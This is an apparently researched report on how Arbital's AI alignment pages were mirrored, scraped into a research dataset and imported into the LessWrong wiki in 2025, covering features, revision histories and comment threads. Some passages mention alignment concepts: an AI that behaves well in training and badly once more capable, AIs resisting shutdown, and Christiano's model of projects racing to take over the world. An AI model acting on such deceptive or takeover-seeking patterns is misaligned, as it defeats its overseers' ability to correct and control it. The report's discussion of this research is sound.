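Licences for text often require anyone who republishes it to name the author, and some require adapted versions to carry the same licence. A publisher cannot tell whether either condition applies to Arbital's pages without knowing which licence Arbital used. Both mirrors have hosted the articles publicly for years and nobody is known to have objected, which would make sense if the licence was permissive, but it would be unwise to print a book of the alignment pages on that basis. A publisher would have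 to ask MIRI, which was to receive Arbital's intellectual property, and perhaps the individual authors.

### The static copy on obormot.net

The simpler of the two mirrors is a set of finished web pages on obormot.net. It originally hosted emmab's first version. After the second came out, the person running the mirror replaced the files and reported that "the math indeed works now".

That person was probably Said Achmiz. A commenter under the first scrape remembered that "Said" had been interested in hosting a static version of Arbital. Achmiz also helps to run GreaterWrong, which keeps its list of known faults on OborWiki. The two mirrors are therefore probably not independent of each other, though both are independent of Arbital and the LessWrong team.

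The static copy has indexes instead of a conventional search box. They list the pages in different orders, with a line of description under each title. Some descriptions are jokes, such as "I can't let you do that, Dave" for *Corrigibility*. Where the author didn't write a description, the indexes seem to show the first line or so of the article.

Arbital's *By Tag* index is probably the most useful one for someone interested in alignment. It lists 16 pages in a row on unsolved problems, such as how to build an AI that lets people shut it down, or one that has as few side effects as possible. These pages presumably share Arbital's tag for open problems in alignment. Newcomers can use the index to find a reading list without knowing any of the titles. Someone looking for a particular phrase is better off downloading emmab's files and searching them on their own computer, which solves the second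 of emmab's original complaints.

The other two indexes seem to preserve part of the public record of who liked and edited which pages. In the index by likes, the guide to Bayes' rule appears at least three times, each time among different pages, most likely because the index lists the pages each user liked. The index by editor repeats pages in a similar way and puts pages by several authors next to one another, so it probably lists each page under everyone who worked on it.

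emmab's program made no judgement about what was worth keeping. Alongside the essays, Arbital's index by editor has the notes from a meeting with Yudkowsky in April 2016, a list of the features he most wanted, and a page for trying out the editor whose description ends in "asdfasfdasfda". Most readers can ignore these. But they are valuable to anyone studying how the site developed, and a person selecting the best pages would probably have thrown them out.

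The conversion from Arbital's markup is incomplete. On a page about Arbital's plans for discussion, "[toc:]" appears where there should be a table of contents. Another code appears where Arbital would have started a note, so the note runs straight on from the sentence before it. A patient reader can still work out what belongs where.

The copy preserves claims less well. In Arbital's index by likes, the description of one of Andreev's posts identifies the three claims the post discusses only by the codes 6th, 6tk and 6tl, so the reader can't tell what they are. Many claims do still have their own pages, including Eric Rogstad's proposition that a colony in space would help against the risks of AI about as much as "a warm scarf". The wording of a claim may therefore be elsewhere in the copy, but the reader has to find it.

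### The GreaterWrong viewer

On 28 June 2019, three days after emmab's second version, a user called clone of saturn announced an Arbital viewer on GreaterWrong. Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta* that clone of saturn and Achmiz maintain GreaterWrong independently of the LessWrong team.

GreaterWrong's own description emphasises speed and usability. Readers can choose between nine visual themes, change the column width, and navigate by keyboard. Long posts get an automatic table of contents. Much of the description covers tools for writing posts and following new comments, which are of little use on a site where nobody writes any more. The speed and readable type are still useful, because Arbital lacked both.

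The source of the viewer's Arbital text is less clear. Bloom explains that GreaterWrong gets LessWrong posts through LessWrong's API, which lets other programs request data from the site. If LessWrong's server goes down, GreaterWrong cannot show new posts. The Arbital viewer cannot have worked this way at first, because Arbital's text was not on LessWrong in 2019. It must have either requested each page from the old Arbital server or used a stored copy.

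The viewer much more likely used a stored copy than relied on Arbital's server. Otherwise it would have been slow whenever Arbital was slow, but a commenter under *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* wrote in 2025 that it had none of the original's loading problems. The copy probably came from emmab. On the day clone of saturn announced the viewer, the commenter who had missed the Solomonoff dialogue added a note that the new scrape contained it and that it "can be viewed on the GreaterWrong version". This note is the only direct statement connecting the scrape to the viewer, and it comes from a reader. The user who had been working on "something similar" could have been clone of saturn, in which case the viewer might use a separate download.

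Yudkowsky corrected a sentence in *Orthogonality Thesis* in November 2023. If the viewer still has the older wording, its copy dates from before the correction, and the viewer can't have a live connection to the old site. That would not prove that emmab made the copy.

Like the static copy, the viewer leaves out a lot. Someone who replied to the comment about loading times, and who seems to have first-hand knowledge of the import, said the viewer lacked "a quite large fraction of Arbital features", including the tabs for choosing between lenses, claims with probabilities, and many small parts of the interface. The same person was glad to have had the viewer and called it a really good resource for linking to.

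Both mirrors were online in 2026. The static copy served its indexes in January and March, and GreaterWrong's Arbital address served its description of the site in May, but this doesn't show that every article loaded.

| | Static copy on obormot.net | GreaterWrong viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | emmab's second version | Probably the same, in stored form |
| Speed | Should be fast, since the server only sends finished files | No loading problems, according to a user in 2025 |
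| Search | Indexes by editor, tag and likes | GreaterWrong has a search page, but it is unclear whether it covers Arbital |
| Missing or damaged | Some notes and tables of contents, claims shown as codes, no voting or personal paths | Tabs for lenses, claims with probabilities, many small features |

The viewer is probably the better choice for reading one essay. The static copy is better for finding out what Arbital contained, and emmab's download is the best protection against both sites disappearing. All three probably have the same gaps, so a page that emmab's program missed in June 2019 is unlikely to be in either mirror.

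### Did the special features matter?

One commenter concluded from emmab's first post that Arbital's "fancy wiki features" had never added much to the value of the text, "say, more than +30%", compared with publishing it somewhere that already existed. The commenter mentioned having analysed the question but gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a rough upper limit.

The plain copies test this idea fairly well, because they present almost the same text with most of the features removed. For the alignment essays, the commenter seems to be largely right. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy* needs the argument, the examples, and perhaps a link to an unfamiliar term, and the static copy provides all of these. emmab had access to the original with all its features but preferred to build a plain version because the original was slow, and some of the features may well have contributed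 to that slowness.

The argument is weaker for the mathematics. Arbital's tag index has four pages on uncountability, the idea that some infinities are bigger than others: the main page, an "intuitive" introduction, a version for readers at a level called Math 1, and a formal definition labelled Math 3. They look like lenses of a single page, but the index lists them separately. The text has survived without the help in choosing a version, so readers who do not know what Math 1 means have to open several pages to find the one for them.

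Some pages make no sense in a plain copy because they were settings for Arbital's software. Readers could mark *Interest in mathematical foundations in Bayesianism* as "wanted" to see extra material in other lessons, and *Ability to read calculus* let them say whether they were comfortable with integral signs. The software could use the answers to choose what to show next. The guide to Bayes' rule, probably Arbital's most successful piece of teaching, depended on these settings to adapt to the reader.

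Claims, which listed named people and the probabilities they gave, are harder to judge. Those lists would be interesting today, particularly for predictions about AI made in 2016. Votes from thousands of people would have been far more interesting, but Arbital never had that many active users. The commenter's 30% may be a fair estimate of what the features added in practice, though Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that they were designed for a much larger site. The copies cannot settle what the features might have become, because they show only how useful the text is without them.

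Even at face value, 30% is substantial for a collection as large as Arbital. It would be a reason to save the text first and deal with the features later, which is roughly what people did.

### Arbital text in research datasets

Arbital's text is also in collections made for computer analysis. The most important is the Alignment Research Dataset, which gathers papers, blog posts, forum posts and transcripts about AI alignment. Kirchner and four colleagues assembled it to study how the field was developing. Its first release dates from 4 June 2022, according to *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022). Volunteers at StampyAI, who also run a question-and-answer site on AI safety, have since taken over the program that collects the texts.

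StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* gives a total of 14,271 documents from all sources, but no separate figure for Arbital. The file list of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* shows that the Arbital file is 3.72 megabytes, less than 1% of the whole. English prose takes about six bytes per word, so the file could hold at most around 600,000 words, and fewer after subtracting links and other information. That is enough for the quarter of a million words that the LessWrong team attribute to Yudkowsky, plus a good deal by other people. Each document occupies one line of the file, so anyone who downloads it can get an exact count by counting the lines.

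StampyAI gives Arbital's own address as the source and does not mention emmab, so the volunteers may have downloaded the site separately. If they did, theirs is the only copy that does not share the gaps in emmab's. It might also include later corrections, depending on when they ran their program.

The dataset as a whole has an MIT licence, but this doesn't indicate the terms for Arbital's text. The collection also includes research papers and entire blogs by many different authors, and StampyAI cannot waive those authors' rights by licensing the collection.

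Each record has a title, authors, text, a date and the original URL. Some also have an alias, tags or the date of the last change. Records have no field for a page's requisites or lenses. The votes field holds a single number, so it can't show that one person gave a claim 20% and another gave it 90%. Records include the number of comments but not their text.

Ordinary readers also can't browse the text online. StampyAI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, has its viewer switched off because the dataset has to run its own code to load. Readers have to download the files and open them with a programming language. That works for a researcher who wants to count how often Yudkowsky used the word "corrigibility", but it is inconvenient for someone who wants to read an explanation of the term.

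Others have since copied the Arbital text from StampyAI into their own collections. One of these labels documents by whether they relate to AI alignment, and it correctly labels Arbital's article on operators, such as addition and subtraction, "Unrelated". The article's wording has survived two rounds of copying, and its formulas are still in LaTeX. Its links still lead to arbital.com, where "set" is page 3jz and "arity" is page 3h8, so readers who follow them for definitions are sent back to the old site.

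## The import into the LessWrong wiki

emmab and the people behind the mirrors worked from outside Arbital. The LessWrong team had help from MIRI when they moved the pages into their own wiki, and they put them on a site where people could go on editing them. They announced the move on 20 February 2025, but they had practised on another wiki more than four years earlier.

### The old LessWrong wiki

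The first version of LessWrong had a companion wiki at a separate address. It ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and still received about two thousand page views a day in September 2020, when the team began moving its contents into the new forum. They moved 573 pages with 266,000 words, close to the number of words Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital.

LessWrong explains in its list of the imported pages that the aim was to keep everything of substance and eventually turn the old wiki off. When in doubt, the team kept the page, even if it looked odd on LessWrong. Ruby, a team member, went through about 600 pages and recorded a decision on each in a spreadsheet. Some pages were still missed. When a reader asked why "Adversarial process" was missing, Ruby found no recorded decision on it and agreed to import it.

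The team treated the pages in three ways:

- Some became new tags, which users attach to posts about the same subject.
- Another 111 covered a concept that already had a tag, so the team had to merge the two texts.
- The rest became "wiki-only" pages, which users cannot attach to posts. The team chose this for concepts that were too obscure or overlapped heavily with another, and for pages that weren't about a concept at all. They did not want people to face three to five nearly identical tags whenever they labelled a post.

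Merging caused the most trouble. The import program attached the old page's edit history to the existing tag but left the tag's text unchanged. Someone had to read both texts, combine them and pick the better passage where they conflicted. Until that happened, the old text was visible only in the history, where it looked as if an editor had replaced it on purpose. One reader complained that in-depth material had disappeared, such as a discussion of persuasion technology on the "Dark Arts" page. The team replied that most of the missing text had not been merged yet.

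Volunteers helped with the cleaning and with repairing links that had not imported correctly. The team built them a dashboard that listed the pages that needed work. Even so, the cleaning took dozens of hours after the program had finished.

A program can copy several hundred pages quickly, but a person has to choose which of two explanations of a concept to keep. The same problem was bound to come up with Arbital, since LessWrong already had its own page on the orthogonality thesis.

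The 2020 project also gave LessWrong a system that Arbital's pages could move into. Tags and wiki pages had become almost the same thing, which the team called a "wiki-tag", and a moderator could turn one into the other by ticking a box. At first, ordinary users could not create wiki-only pages, which existed mainly to hold material from the old wiki. The team began allowing this in 2025 because most of Arbital's pages made more sense as wiki pages than as tags.

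### From the idea to the announcement

People at LessWrong had wanted parts of Arbital for years. Around the time the company closed, someone asked which of its features would be hard to transplant. Another person replied that a system for assembling pages into a path would be hard to build, but that a programmer could add nearly all the others one at a time. The features this person missed most were claims and the summaries that appeared over links. Somebody evidently working on the new LessWrong wanted both too, but thought the forum should get its basic functions right first.

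By about 2024, when Habryka described Arbital's decay, he was thinking of importing the text as well. He also wanted LessWrong to have more pages that authors would keep up to date and others could cite as a stable reference, since forum posts are usually tied to the time they were written. He thought the arrival of Arbital's content might be a natural time to encourage this kind of writing.

RobertM, a LessWrong developer and administrator since July 2022, posted the announcement with jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby. They do not say who did which part of the work or how long it took. They had introduced a new design for wiki pages a few weeks earlier, partly to find bugs before importing Arbital's content and partly, they joked, to see how many people complained.

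The team say little about MIRI's role except that they worked with it on the migration. Since MIRI was to receive Arbital's software and rights, it was the obvious organisation to give permission. It may also have supplied the data, or put the team in touch with someone who could. The imported pages have edit histories going back to Arbital's active years. The team could have downloaded these through the old site, but more likely they got them from a copy of the database, which would have been the easiest source. If so, somebody managed in 2025 to do what Patrick Stevens had been told in 2018 was too difficult.

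The team moved only the public content, so anything Arbital's users had kept private, such as unpublished drafts, would have stayed behind. The public content seems to have included a good deal of Arbital's own planning. LessWrong now hosts discussions in which people who were evidently building Arbital consider how to help readers browse its categories and how to keep its period of mathematics pages from looking like a failure to outsiders.

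In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team give the old site's poor condition as the reason for migrating. Their fuller reasons for the 2020 import apply just as well to Arbital. The pages would appear in LessWrong's search results and benefit from any feature the forum added, and the forum's active users might keep them current.

The move gave Arbital's pages paid maintainers, but it also made the pages dependent on Lightcone Infrastructure, the donor-funded non-profit that employs the LessWrong team. In its 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone asked for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months and reported having around $200,000 in the bank. Two of its three biggest funders had stopped supporting it. LessWrong alone cost more than $1 million a year, and Lightcone estimated that advertising would bring in about $40,000.

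### Which features came across

The team imported what they call "a decent chunk" of Arbital's features. They rebuilt some for every wiki page on LessWrong. They kept others only on the pages from Arbital, where readers can see them but authors cannot use them for anything new.

| Treatment | Feature | On LessWrong after the import |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt for general use | Lenses | Tabs on a wiki page. Users can write new ones and link directly to any of them. |
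| | Likes | Users can like a page or a single lens, and others can see who did. Likes set the order of the Concepts page, LessWrong's index of its wiki. |
| | Summaries | Authors can write one or more. If there are several, the preview over a link shows them as titled tabs. |
| | Links to unwritten pages | A link to a wiki address that has no page yet appears in red. |
| | Claims | The team revived LessWrong's own earlier tool for recording predictions. |
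| Limited, read-only, on imported pages | Guides and paths | Arbital's existing ones remain, but authors can't make new ones. |
| | Requisites | Imported pages keep theirs. Authors can't add any to new pages. |
| | Page speeds and relationships | The same. Page speeds presumably show how quickly an explanation moves. |
| Not carried over, or no replacement announced | Karma for authors from likes | Likes do not affect any user's karma. |
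| | Readers' records of what they already know | The team announced no equivalent. |
| | Paths worked out afresh for each reader | The team announced no equivalent. |

The results fit the early prediction about which features would be hard. Hover summaries and claims, the two that people most missed, are in the first group. Paths are available only as Arbital left them. The team say they kept the read-only features to preserve as much of the old content's structure as possible. New requisites can't be added, so someone who writes a LessWrong page on a newer alignment idea cannot mark *Orthogonality Thesis* as something to read first.

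Under the announcement, the commenter who praised GreaterWrong's viewer but listed what it lacked also mentioned "tons of other small UI things which were a lot of work to import". This interface work is the main difference between the import and the volunteers' copies, which preserve much the same text.

#### A different use for lenses

LessWrong kept the name "lenses" but changed their purpose. Arbital intended them for readers with different backgrounds and discouraged using them for disagreement. LessWrong's team introduced them as "Opinionated tabs!" and encourages people to use them to disagree.

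A commenter, apparently a member of the team, explained the reasoning. The main difficulty of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. An expert who finds a weak Wikipedia article may be able to write a much better one, but that is a lot of work, and the author of the existing version is likely to want it back. On LessWrong, the expert can put the new version in a lens and leave the old text alone. LessWrong sorts lenses by likes, so a better version can eventually replace the original. The commenter hoped this would also make pages read less as if a committee had written them.

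Another commenter remembered the older meaning and objected that lenses were just versions for different audiences, such as programmers, professors and ordinary readers. In the small argument about the name that followed, people suggested "version", "variant" and "perspective", and one reader found "lens" disorienting because it sounded like an automatically generated view of the same material.

When Habryka first suggested more wiki-like writing, a critic made a more serious objection to the plan itself, warning that wikis with several versions of each page had nearly always been abandoned and giving Arbital as an example. Even successful wikis have few serious editors, and dividing those editors among parallel versions leaves each version neglected. The critic proposed keeping one shared entry at the top of each page, with signed personal entries below that only their authors could edit.

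LessWrong's lenses partly do this, since they also give individual writers a place of their own. The forum has many more active writers than Arbital ever had, so the experiment is more likely to succeed there. But writers still have to choose a wiki page over an ordinary post, even though the post will probably get more attention in its first week. Nobody seems to have published a count of the lenses users have added since the import.

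Lenses would also help with the problem that took up so much time in 2020. If Arbital and LessWrong both had a page on a concept, the team could show the two texts as neighbouring tabs instead of merging them.

#### The return of claims

LessWrong once let authors put interactive predictions into their posts, using software run by an organisation called Ought. When Ought shut down the interface this relied on, the LessWrong team copied the existing questions and predictions to their own site and made them read-only. They considered the tool almost identical to Arbital's claims feature, so they brought it back as part of the import.

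Arbital also had a scale for agreement with claims about what ought to happen. The team mention only the revival of predictions, so that scale may have no counterpart on LessWrong. They also do not mention whether they transferred the votes that named people had cast on Arbital.

The team added one feature that did not come from Arbital, the ability to attach a short reaction to a particular passage of a wiki page. They also extended an article's edit history page, which now includes changes to lenses and summaries, comments, and each time someone applied the tag to a post.

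### How likes order the Concepts page

LessWrong used to let people vote on each revision of a wiki page. The team had hoped this would reward good editing, but it didn't work well, and they point out that votes on revisions could never have shown readers which pages were good. They replaced these votes with a version of Arbital's likes.

A like counts for as much as the user's strong vote, which on LessWrong carries more weight for people with a lot of karma. Every page has a score from its likes, and so does every lens. To decide where a page belongs in the list, the software takes the highest of these scores:

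position score = max(score of the main page, score of lens 1, score of lens 2, …)

In the team's example, page A has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, while page B has 40. Page A is ranked by its lens's score of 50, so it appears above page B, although people like B's main text more than A's.

Because a page's score is the highest score among its lenses, authors can't move it up the list by adding lots of mediocre ones. A page with five lenses of 10 points each scores 10 and ranks well below a single article with 40. If the software added the scores, the page would have 50 points and rank above the article.

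One reader objected that heavily used tags without a good article were hard to find. "Rationality Quotes" had 136 tagged posts but took many clicks to reach because it had no likes. The reader suggested ranking pages by something like (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the page's karma and t the number of tagged posts. "Rationality Quotes" would score 10 × 146 = 1,460, while an Arbital essay with 50 karma and no tagged posts would score 60 × 10 = 600. This would help people who use the index to find posts, but it would push many of the imported pages far down the list, because Arbital's writers wrote them as articles and not as labels.

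The person who replied, evidently from the team, preferred to leave the order to people's judgement. But they also said that much of the karma at that point came from them and Ben Pace, who had gone through the pages together. The order therefore largely reflected two people's taste when the import went public. This also suggests that any likes carried over from Arbital made little difference.

### What is known about the conversion

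LessWrong runs on Forum Magnum, whose code is public. The team wrote it in 2017 to replace the site's first version, a modified copy of Reddit's code that had become difficult to maintain. But nobody seems to have published notes on how the team converted Arbital's pages, and no import script has turned up. The introduction to the code in LessWrong's repository, as of May 2024, predates the import and describes only the system that Arbital's text had to fit into.

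LessWrong's software stores its content in PostgreSQL rather than MySQL, the database program Arbital used. By default, authors write in a visual editor similar to a word processor, whereas Arbital's authors typed Markdown. The software keeps successive versions of a long text in a separate table of revisions, which gave the team an obvious place for Arbital's edit histories.

The developers had standard procedures for large database changes. They could test a change on a temporary copy of the development database without disturbing their colleagues. For one-time changes, the guidelines call for code that can run a second time without duplicating or damaging anything. Both precautions would have been useful in an import of this size, but it is unclear whether the team used them.

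The team must at least have converted Arbital's special markup for summaries and other features, and matched its page IDs to LessWrong URLs. The available code does not show how they did either.

### The reading list

One minute after the announcement, Ruby and RobertM posted *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a guide to what they considered the best of the imported pages. They explained that Arbital's pages had no set order and that few people had read them, perhaps because the site never became popular. The original site and two mirrors were still online, so the articles were "lost" only in this sense.

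The list has 38 numbered entries in two tiers of nineteen. The team first chose about twenty pages that they found especially engaging and valuable, then ordered them based on their own taste and comments from test readers paid to review the choices. This description fits the first tier, and it is unclear whether the test readers also saw the second.

The most appealing pages come first, but a reader who starts at the top should not miss any major prerequisite. For example, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* replaces the vague idea of a machine that is "smarter than you" with a machine that never makes a mistake you could have predicted. The next entry, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, applies this idea to companies. These rules also allow some odd placements, such as *Hard problem of corrigibility* in fifth place, ten places ahead of *Corrigibility*.

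The second tier contains pages that the team rate just as highly for quality but find less accessible or of narrower interest. It starts with three mathematics pages and the dialogue on Solomonoff induction that emmab's first copy had missed. Several later entries continue arguments from the first tier:

- *Utility indifference* discusses a proposed solution to the hard problem of corrigibility.
- *Problem of fully updated deference* deals with a plan to make an AI uncertain about its own goals, so that it will let people shut it down because they know something about those goals that it doesn't.
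- *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers an objection to the orthogonality thesis. According to the objection, an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that only needs them to make paperclips.

The last of these is entry 37, while *Orthogonality Thesis* is entry 4. Someone who reads only the first tier will read about the thesis without this defence of it.

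The list's title is a little misleading, because the list includes an introduction to economics for machine-learning specialists who worry about unemployment, and the guide to the axiom of choice, which Arbital credited to Mark Chimes. The list covers 38 different pages even though *Advanced agent properties* appears in both tiers, because its second entry covers two pages.

Some descriptions connect Arbital's vocabulary with later research. *Context disaster* is about an AI that behaves well during training and badly once it is more capable or in a new situation. The team add that people would now call this "misgeneralization". A newcomer searching for that word could easily have missed the original page.

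In a footnote, the team state that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had endorsed the selection or the order. The list therefore shows what LessWrong's staff valued in 2025, and citing it as Yudkowsky's own ranking of his work would be a mistake. In the same footnote, the team point readers to a view of the Concepts page that highlights everything from Arbital.

The list partly makes up for the missing personal paths, though it gives everyone the same route and assumes they want a general introduction. One advantage is that people tested it.

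LessWrong presents the original list as a wiki page, which editors can change. The team published a fixed copy as a post so that more people would see it.

### How readers responded

By about April 2025, the announcement had 279 points and 30 comments, and the reading list had 207 points and 9 comments. These were the two highest scores on the page of RobertM's posts that lists them. Two of the team's ordinary feature announcements from 2024 had 77 and 71 points. The LessWrong members who voted were clearly pleased, but points don't measure how many people read the articles. The reading list had only two more points in a copy from July 2025 or later, so most of the voting took place in the first weeks.

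The team also recommended the reading list by selecting it as a "curated" post. The person who wrote the notice found that the pages clarified even familiar ideas, such as corrigibility and the orthogonality thesis. The concept of epistemic and instrumental efficiency was new to them, and they thought it useful for understanding increasingly powerful AI. This praise came from the team that had done the import, but it gave a specific reason to read pages that were then eight to ten years old.

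One reader who received the list by email reported that every link in it was broken. The post used shortened addresses beginning with "/w/", which work on LessWrong because the browser adds the site's name. The email had no site name for the browser to add, so the links pointed to a server named "w".

Several commenters under the announcement wanted better tools for editors. One asked for a prominent feed of recent changes, arguing that any community of wiki editors would gather there. Another wanted a list of the articles a person had contributed to, because the existing list showed every edit separately. The team agreed that such a list was an obvious thing to want but did not have it yet.

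Another reader wanted to argue with *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. Pressing the comment button hid the article and showed an invitation to ask questions and propose changes to the wikitag. The reader asked whether there was a good way to comment on the argument itself. Someone replied that the wording should probably change, but that it made sense to make comments less prominent on wiki pages because many comments go out of date. That reasoning suits an encyclopedia better than it suits Arbital's essays, which defend disputed positions and had some of the best objections to those positions in their comments.

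No readership figures for the imported pages have appeared. LessWrong as a whole gets about 20 million views a year, or roughly 55,000 a day, according to Lightcone's 2024 appeal, and most of those were presumably of posts. Andreev estimated that Arbital had 50 to 200 readers a day during its mathematics period. If one in every 200 LessWrong views went to an imported page, those pages would get about 270 views a day. Views and readers are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the pages would need only a tiny share of LessWrong's traffic to match their audience on Arbital.

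## How faithful the imported pages are, and who controls them now

Judging by the *Orthogonality Thesis* page, the LessWrong team imported Arbital's articles accurately, but their dates, comments and edit histories need to be read with more care. The page is a good test because Yudkowsky revised it for years, other people debated it in the comments, and LessWrong already had a page on the subject.

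### The article in two copies

GreaterWrong's Arbital viewer and the Alignment Forum, which shows the same wiki pages as LessWrong, have the same article, word for word. Both versions run from the one-sentence statement of the thesis to a section called "Epistemic status", where the Alignment Forum version ends.

On GreaterWrong, Arbital's page goes on for more than 2,000 words. Most of this is leftover draft, including an older version of the section on David Hume, an empty heading and several notes beginning "Todo", but it also includes one nearly finished argument that is missing from the article proper. A sceptic might say that the case for the thesis proves too much, because similar reasoning would show that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. According to the draft, this objection works against the weakest argument, that the space of possible minds is so large it must contain almost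 anything, but not against the stronger ones. An agent that wants paperclips can do science as well as one that wants people to be happy, since both can see that science is useful. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of an agent that gets arithmetic wrong.

This part of the mirror contains a marker labelled "comment" and a stray HTML tag, which suggests that someone on Arbital had hidden the draft from readers and that the viewer fails to hide it. LessWrong has the draft only in the page's revision history, where one entry shows the beginning of Arbital's draft, with 1,922 more words available, about the length of the rest.

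The mathematics is in better condition on LessWrong than on the mirror. Yudkowsky writes a "less than" sign with a small V beside it to mean "is worse than, according to the values V". LaTeX uses an underscore to make the V small, but Markdown uses a pair of underscores to make text italic. The viewer seems to have treated many of the underscores as Markdown and removed them, so the V is often full size, and a few formulas appear as raw code. The worst damage is in a sentence about whether one set of values can be more justified than another, where the mirror has "\llW", which is not a LaTeX command. The Alignment Forum's copy of Arbital's page has the whole sentence.

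The LessWrong copy also includes an instruction to start with "Paperclip maximizer", which the viewer's copy lacks. The viewer includes a line of description for each parent and child page, while LessWrong lists only titles. Neither copy has a lens for this page, so we can't use it to judge how well lenses transferred. Both copies also lack the votes, although the comments show that people voted.

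The viewer's copy includes the correction Yudkowsky made in November 2023, so this version of the page cannot have come from emmab's June 2019 scrape, which had looked like the probable source of the viewer's text. Someone or some program must have fetched the page again after the correction, probably from the old site, since LessWrong's article doesn't include the hidden draft.

### What the revision history records

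LessWrong shows the page's 33 revisions ten at a time, with the editor, the date and usually the number of characters added and removed. Matching those numbers with the changes in wording gives a fairly good account of the more important recent edits:

| Date | Editor | Characters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2017 | Yudkowsky | +971, −44 | Almost certainly added "Epistemic status", on who still disputes the thesis |
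| 17 February 2018 | Yudkowsky | +417, −77 | Apparently qualified the statement that some possible AIs are "nice" |
| 5 December 2018 | Yudkowsky | +61, −13 | Changed "no disadvantage" to "no operational disadvantage due to its simpler utility function" |
| 8 June 2022 | Bensinger | None shown | Probably hid the old draft |
| 19 November 2023 | Yudkowsky | +28, −17 | Corrected the strong form of the thesis |
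| 20 February 2025 | Morpheus | +23, −22 | Unclear, with a net gain of one character |

Of the latest ten entries, Bensinger's is the most likely to have removed the draft, although it looked as if it might be a change of settings. The draft is well over 10,000 characters long, and the other nine entries are far too small to account for its removal. If he hid the text without deleting it, that would also explain why the viewer still has it in a copy from after November 2023.

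These dates matter to anyone who cites the page as evidence of what Yudkowsky thought at a particular time. "Epistemic status" says that the authors know of nobody who thinks that sufficiently capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly goals. It then reports Paul Christiano's concern that perhaps only some goals, and not the human-friendly ones, can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. This passage describes opinion in the summer of 2017, but without the history, a reader might assume that it was in the article from the start or that it describes opinion in 2025.

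Even a trivial edit changes the date at the top of an article, which can make the article look years newer than it is. Only the page history shows otherwise. LessWrong lists this page as last updated on 20 February 2025, the day of the import, because a user called Morpheus edited it that day. The edit made the page one character longer, as adding a single space would. By contrast, the imported copy of *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by alexei and Eric B, still has the date 20 December 2016.

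The history also has a gap. Some time after November 2023, somebody replaced the short definition on LessWrong's own page with text copied from Arbital. The copied text includes Yudkowsky's correction, so it must have been copied after he made it. RobertM then repaired a formula in it. Neither edit appears in the present list, which goes straight from Yudkowsky's edit to one by Morpheus. The team seem to have replaced LessWrong's history of the page with Arbital's, or at least moved it elsewhere. The present list is fine for studying Yudkowsky's text, but anyone who wants to know what LessWrong's readers saw in 2024 will have to look in a web archive.

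### A discussion from three sites

At one point before the import, the discussion page for LessWrong's article had a single comment, which reproduced a conversation from the old wiki, including Rmoehn's 2016 suggestion that the wiki send people to Arbital. The page now has 26 comments, including the wiki conversation, at least two long exchanges from Arbital, several newer objections and some bug reports.

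Christiano (2015) began the more technical of the Arbital exchanges on 28 December. He was surprised at how confident the voters were, and thought 99% was "clearly crazy" if the thesis meant that an agent with any goal could be as efficient as any other agent. Yudkowsky, who had evidently given that figure himself, replied that he had not done so lightly. He asked whether the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the efficiency gap shrinks to nothing as the agents become more sophisticated, but he thought 99% was far too high even if 50% efficiency was enough.

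He gave several ways the thesis could fail. For example, an AI that only wants to spread its own influence might have an advantage because it would not need to keep its internal processes working towards another goal. He thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception, which would be bad news because an AI that shared our values would be at a disadvantage.

To estimate the cost of a small handicap, Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one certain to win. Each project's productivity varies randomly, with a log-normal distribution and a standard deviation of a factor of two. He gives only the answer for a project with a 5% handicap, but it follows from the standard formula:

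P(win) = Φ(ln 0.95 ÷ (√2 × ln 2)) ≈ Φ(−0.05) ≈ 48%

Here Φ is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given value. The handicap reduces the project's chance of winning from 50% to 48%. It matters more if the race is long enough for luck to even out or has more competitors. Christiano called the loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

Some of this is hard to follow on LessWrong because the comments refer to things that are no longer there:

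- The votes that surprised Christiano are missing.
- Andreev, who joined the exchange, admits that "the website" does not yet support arguments well. He means Arbital, but a newcomer could easily think he means LessWrong.
- In January 2016 Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that the page listed six arguments in order of strength, with Hume's second. Hume's is now fourth. Geraschenko's complaint about number six makes little sense without the version of the page he was reading.
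- Another commenter objects that the section on moral internalism gets the term wrong, since philosophers use it for a claim about what moral words mean. The present article distinguishes that view from a stronger one, so it already answers part of the objection.
- Rmoehn's complaint that the article explains too little is about LessWrong's old page. It now appears under the Arbital article that Rmoehn recommended instead.

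The newer comments return to a question the article discusses at length, whether an intelligent agent would change its own goals. Yudkowsky argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, and that a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to change its goal. One commenter objects that a goal is only something stored in the machine, so a machine that can reason well enough can always alter it. Another partly agrees, arguing that the thesis is about which goals can go with which level of intelligence at a given moment and doesn't imply that the combination will last. This commenter adds that people knowingly do things that change their values, such as travelling and getting married.

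Some of the confusion predates the import. Arbital did not allow replies to replies, which Christiano complained about twice during the exchange, so LessWrong had no finer structure to import. The static copy on obormot.net is a good place to read the conversation because it still has the replies in their original order, with their authors' names. Anyone quoting from LessWrong's version should check the author, date and position of each comment on the live page, because text copies tend to run the comments together.

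### Reported errors and repairs

One conversion error predates the import. A reader of LessWrong's page asked what the word "null" was supposed to link to in the phrase "policy null". The phrase should have been "policy π₀", but the symbol had turned into "null" when somebody copied Arbital's text into the page. RobertM traced the mistake to that revision and corrected it. The correction was already in LessWrong's history by January 2025, so the error is not evidence of how well the February import worked.

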